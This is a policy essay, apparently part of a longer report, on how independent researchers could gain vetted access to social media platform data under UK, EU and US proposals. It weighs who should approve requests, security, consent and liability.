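Platforms know their data best but have the least reason to share it. Approving a request earns a company some goodwill at best, while a leak can cost it billions, as Facebook learned from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Refusing has usually cost nothing. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found in *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) that researchers often struggle to learn why a company has turned them down, or to appeal.

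A regulator has no product to defend, but it too risks more by approving a request than by refusing one. If an approved researcher leaks teenagers' viewing histories, everybody will know who approved her, whereas nobody will know what a good project would have found if the regulator turned it down. A large company can also easily afford to challenge an approval in court, while few academics can afford to challenge a refusal. The Irish regulator's rejection of Goanta and Iamnitchi's request is what one would expect given these incentives, although the application also had real faults.

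A university knows whether an applicant has finished her training or broken rules before. But it also has a financial reason to approve her, because it wants her grant. Its ethics committee judges one project at a time, so it would not notice if her results could be combined with another university's to expose someone. A university also has limited authority over what its researchers do outside it. Aleksandr Kogan worked at the University of Cambridge, but he collected data for Cambridge Analytica through a private company.

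An intermediary body would see applications from many universities to many platforms and could learn from each, but it would need legal powers. Social Science One had none, and could do little when Facebook took twenty months to produce a dataset. Even a regulator can meet resistance. *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed figures on content moderation.

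In 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of academics and fact-checkers, proposed an independent intermediary for Europe. It would have reviewed both researchers' plans and the datasets and documentation that platforms supplied. The DSA allows "independent advisory mechanisms" but gives the decision to national regulators.

The four could also share the work. A university is well placed to vouch for the applicant, and an intermediary to judge the project. A regulator can then compel the platform to provide access. The platform should be able to warn the other three about security problems, but it does not need a veto for that.

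### The United Kingdom's choice

Parliament has left ministers almost free to decide. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since August 2025, lets them make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Ministers can ask Ofcom to run the scheme, choose another suitable body or create a new one. They can provide for appeals, charge fees to researchers and companies, and grant powers of entry, inspection and audit. An audit power would be especially valuable because the European rules do not require an independent check that a company's records are complete.

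The Act counts research as independent unless it is done on behalf of a regulated service. A journalist or a charity could qualify, but so could a hedge fund or a foreign ministry that studied online safety. Ministers will have to narrow who qualifies in the regulations, which they can limit to particular kinds of researcher, service and data.

Ofcom set out the options in July 2025. The most modest is to clarify the existing law on scraping and donated data, which would probably not open up much non-public data. The alternatives would create new duties:

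| Ofcom's model | Who approves researchers? | Who holds the data? | What could researchers get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The platform, with a regulator to enforce the rules | The platform | Types of data fixed in advance |
| Direct access intermediary | An intermediary | The platform | Much the same types of data |
| Notice to service | An intermediary, which also helps to assess each request | The platform | Datasets made for one project, including private data |
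| Repository | An intermediary | The intermediary, or the platform behind the intermediary's portal | Possibly data that direct access would not include |

Direct access could be quick and cheap to administer, but researchers would have no say in which data they got. The notice-to-service model suits a team with an unusual question. Ofcom considers vetted access under the DSA an example of this model. A repository would help universities that cannot build a secure system themselves. But if it kept copies from several platforms in one data centre, a single break-in could expose data about users of all of them.

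Ofcom did not choose between the models. It thought that no single model was likely to meet every need and that ministers could combine them. It was also unsure whether any existing authority, presumably including Ofcom itself, had the skills to act as the intermediary.

The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce wants ministers to build most of this. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the taskforce, which has two professors as chairs and no enforcement powers. Its interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (June 2026), made seven recommendations, including a secure repository, a legal right to request data similar to the DSA's, and an obligation on platforms to document the data they hand over.

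The taskforce published its final report on 9 September 2026. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the taskforce's three routes: clearer rules on scraping, a standard way for users to donate their data, and a statutory intermediary that would help manage accreditation, data governance and secure access. Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, explains that regulators could publish guidance on scraping soon, while an intermediary would take longer because its legal basis and governance would have to come first.

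Even the guidance may be slow to arrive. In June the taskforce asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, to write it. That office now faces an independent review of its culture, accountability and governance, according to a letter to MPs from ministers Nandy and Reynolds (2026).

The government supports access for researchers in principle but has not chosen a model. On 30 March 2026 Baroness Lloyd said the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations and was still designing a framework with Ofcom, researchers and companies (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). By September the government had moved online harms policy to another department, and Boutopoulou wrote that month that decisions on the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design were still outstanding.

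Diplomacy may be one reason for the delay. Figueiredo (2025) suggested in *Platforms face UK push for researcher data access* that ministers might be cautious about imposing new obligations on American platforms during tension with the United States. Once ministers have a draft, both Houses of Parliament must approve it.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40, but the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create one. Under the current bill, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, two federal agencies would jointly run a process for approving projects: the National Science Foundation, which funds research, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Researchers at American universities and nonprofits could apply for non-commercial projects in the public interest, but they could not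 get direct messages, biometric data or precise locations. Excluding direct messages would protect users' most private data but hinder research on harms that happen mainly in private, such as the grooming of children.

Senators published a first draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and introduced the bill in 2022, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. They reintroduced it in 2023. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, sponsored the latest version, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). They introduced it on 1 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee the same day, the last action listed in wtfvote.us' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025).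 The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would face two constitutional objections if it became law. First, companies could argue that forcing them to disclose information violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as a form of expression, and a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. The bill's supporters can answer that giving facts to a researcher in confidence is very different from publishing opinions on controversial topics. That answer is stronger for vetted researchers' access than for the bill's public disclosures about algorithms and moderation.

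Requiring companies to share data could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. If a federal agency orders a company to give private records to a researcher at a state university, a court might treat this as a government search. Removing names and banning the transfer of the data to other parts of government would help. Nobody can be sure how courts would rule until Congress passes a law authorizing such orders.

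Scraping requires no one's approval, so American researchers depend heavily on courts to protect it. In 2022, an appeals court ruled in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that scraping public pages probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. But hiQ later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's terms of service, and most platforms' terms forbid scraping.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of the site. A federal court in California dismissed the case. Ofcom points out that the threat of expensive proceedings can deter researchers even though courts have dismissed some of these lawsuits. A safe harbour would reduce the threat by protecting researchers from such claims if they follow set conditions. The 2021 draft of the American bill contained one for researchers and journalists who took steps to protect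 privacy, and Boutopoulou suggests a statutory safe harbour for the UK.

### Who is left out?

Most schemes grant trust more readily to institutions than to individuals. Ofcom heard that companies often limit their data-sharing agreements to researchers who have academic posts or enough legal help to negotiate a complicated contract. Article 40 lets some civil society groups apply, but applicants must give details of funding and scope, a requirement that suits academics' schedules better than those of campaign groups. Journalists at commercial newspapers would not qualify for the American scheme unless they also had a post at a university or nonprofit.

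These exclusions would remove some of the best overseers. Without such overseers, the public would not have Amnesty's test of TikTok's feed, AI Forensics' audit of TikTok's research interface, or Reuters' report on Meta's study of unhappy teenagers.

Rules on commercial independence can exclude people too. Ofcom notes that many researchers, inside and outside universities, combine public grants with consultancy or money from technology companies. A strict ban on such income would favour researchers with secure public funding, while a lax rule would admit some who depend on the company they are studying. It seems better to have researchers disclose their commercial ties and then judge each project individually.

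A researcher at a university with little money may struggle to get access even if she meets every formal condition, because the university has no data protection lawyer to help with her application and no secure computing system. A shared repository or clean room would provide the secure system, but the university would still need money to hire staff who can help with applications. The taskforce asks for funding for skills and institutional support as well as for secure facilities.

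How people get access to data can matter more than how many are admitted. Admitting more people would probably increase the risk of misuse if each of them received a copy of the data. Suppose every project that holds files has a 0.5% chance of a serious leak each year. With 200 projects, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If researchers instead worked in a clean room that cut the risk to 0.02% per project, the chance with 1,000 projects would be about 18%. These rates are invented, and a break-in at a shared clean room could affect every project at once.

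Affiliation is also weak evidence of good behaviour, as the cases of Kogan and the leaked LLaMA weights suggest.

Journalists pose a special difficulty because they may want to name the person behind an influential account, whereas academics usually want to publish statistics. It would be reasonable to let reporters commission or run aggregate analyses without giving them individual viewing histories. A broader right to public data would be more useful for reporting on public figures and advertisers, whose identities are often the point of the story.

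### What platforms fear

Project DisCo's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, from a blog run by a trade association for technology companies, gives the industry's main objections to the British plan. A company can replace names with codes, but it does not know whether a researcher has other data that might reveal the names. Hostile states could also try to get past the vetting. The post cites Yandex, a Russian company's browser, which was listed for months as a possible default browser under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

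Security is a fair reason to be strict about who gets individual records and where they go, but a poor reason to refuse access through a clean room or to reject applicants who would never see such records. British law also makes it a crime to re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of whoever is responsible for the data, although this is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

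Some companies told Ofcom that even a public list of their data could help attackers and reveal secrets about their algorithms. Ofcom accepts that the concern may be justified but thinks the risk depends on how a scheme works. A list can show that a platform records watch time for each video without revealing how its recommender system weighs that signal.

Project DisCo also warns that researchers may misunderstand data that a company collected for its own purposes. The concern is sound, but the post proposes giving companies a formal mechanism to prevent misleading uses of their data, which they could easily turn into a veto over unwelcome findings. Ofcom notes that researchers may already face legal risks if a company says they have misinterpreted its data. Giving companies a right to comment before publication, but leaving the final decision to the researcher, would catch honest mistakes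 without creating a veto. Better documentation would prevent many of these mistakes.

The industry's most practical complaint is that careless applicants can impose large costs on companies if researchers can request anything for free. Project DisCo proposes starting with a few defined, aggregated datasets. These would be cheap and safe to provide, but aggregation would hide the teenagers with the most extreme feeds. Project DisCo also criticises the EU for giving companies only 15 days to respond, but under the final European rules that deadline applies only to asking for changes to a request.

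The post also advises the UK to wait for lessons from Europe. The European scheme has started so slowly that this wait could be very long, and the UK could learn from the delays without repeating them.

### When a government wants the data

When a researcher receives files, a government has another place to look for them. Large platforms have lawyers who specialise in resisting excessive demands from police and prosecutors. A university may have less experience and less money to resist them, and in some countries the state runs the universities. Data that political scientists want, such as who watched which political videos, would also interest a repressive government.

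The safest approach is for researchers to hold no data worth seizing. With remote execution or a clean room, they have only their code and approved results to hand over. Where researchers must hold records, lawmakers could protect platform data with something like the certificates of confidentiality available to American health researchers. These certificates generally prevent anyone from forcing researchers to identify participants in legal proceedings.

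Governments can also pressure researchers without wanting their data. In 2023 Republicans in Congress subpoenaed Stanford University over its researchers' work on online misinformation. In December 2025 the US State Department accused five Europeans, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, of pressing platforms to censor Americans, and imposed visa bans on them. Naming researchers in a public register of approved projects may make them easier targets, so a gatekeeper should be able to publish what a project studies but keep the names confidential if there is a real threat.

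The body that decides which researchers get access could favour the government. A ministry that controls approvals might welcome studies of foreign propaganda and delay studies of its own advertising. Ofcom argues that independence has to mean independence from governments as well as companies. An intermediary with fixed terms for its board, published reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would be harder to influence, though ministers could still cut its budget.

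### Should users have a say?

Users who scroll through a feed do not expect an academic to study their history. Some companies told Ofcom that they often need users' consent before they can share data for research. But a company could instead rely on a legal duty to supply the data, as under the DSA. The British Act allows for this by requiring anyone who assesses whether a disclosure would break data protection law to take the new duty into account.

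Requiring everyone's consent would make many studies useless. When Meta invited Facebook users to join its election research, very few agreed, and those who did were unusually active. An opt-out would keep far more people in the data, but it could still distort the result. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 teenagers are in a rabbit hole, a true rate of 1%. If 5% of all the teenagers opt out, including 30% of those in the rabbit hole, the data will cover 95,000 teenagers, 700 of them in the rabbit hole. The measured rate will be 0.74%, about a quarter too low.

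Users' wishes still matter. For aggregate statistics produced inside a secure system, public notice and an independent review seem sufficient, though an opt-out may be worth some loss of accuracy if many people object. A researcher who wants to read someone's conversations with a chatbot should ask that person's permission.

Consent works best for donated data. Megan Wood, of the long-running health study Born in Bradford, writes in the taskforce's interim report that researchers have mostly asked children how long they spend online, which does not reveal what they see there. She would like children in the study to be able to donate their records easily, but finds platforms' cooperation opaque and discretionary. Even with donation, consent is incomplete, because a girl's messages also contain her friends' words and she cannot consent for them, just as the people who took Kogan's quiz could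 not consent for their friends.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Liability rules affect who gets access, because anyone who might have to pay for a leak will try to prevent it, often by keeping people out.

| Who bears the cost of a leak | What this encourages |
|---|---|
| The platform, whatever the cause | Refusals, thin datasets and close monitoring of researchers |
| The university | Good supervision, but mainly at universities that can afford the risk |
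| The researcher personally | Honest people stay away, and victims are unlikely to get much money |
| Whoever controlled the safeguard that failed | Each party looks after its own part, but they may argue about whose part failed |

European and British law already points towards the last division, since those who decide how to use personal data are responsible for protecting them. A university that stored a platform's files badly could face a fine. If the platform and the university shared responsibility for the leak, a victim could claim full compensation from either, which would have to recover the other's share. This is good for victims, but they are likely to sue the richer organisation, and a platform that fears this will want tight control. Ofcom found that lawyers on both sides already tend to advise caution about transferring data.

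A better rule would protect a platform from liability for what happens after it has delivered the right data securely to an approved place. The platform would remain liable for sending the wrong records or for a leak from its own clean room. The university would be liable for its own systems and staff, and a researcher would face personal penalties only for serious misconduct, such as deliberately identifying someone in the data. An intermediary that ran a clean room would be liable for its security, so it would need insurance or public backing.

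Scraping leaves researchers with more of the risk. Katharine Dommett, the taskforce's co-chair, writes in the interim report that scraping is a legal grey area in which platforms can sue researchers and their institutions. Cautious universities may therefore forbid a lawful method. A safe harbour would help universities as much as researchers.

The choice of who pays the running costs creates similar incentives. If researchers pay, they have a reason to request only what they need, but prices soon exclude some of them. At 2026 prices, a two-year project in the University of Michigan's clean room costs $9,904 in access fees. Ofcom notes that fixed monthly charges are especially hard on long-term studies. If platforms pay for everything, researchers may make more requests, but platforms have a good reason to build efficient tools. If taxpayers pay, access depends on the next government budget.

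The British Act lets ministers charge both researchers and companies, so funding could come from both. A levy on the largest platforms could cover most of the cost of an intermediary, with a small fee for applicants who can afford it. The levy should not depend on how many requests a company approves, because the company would then pay more for each approval. Charities and public funders could pay for training and legal help. The Columbia-Hertie Working Group (2025) brought together more than 120 experts to identify where such money would be most useful.
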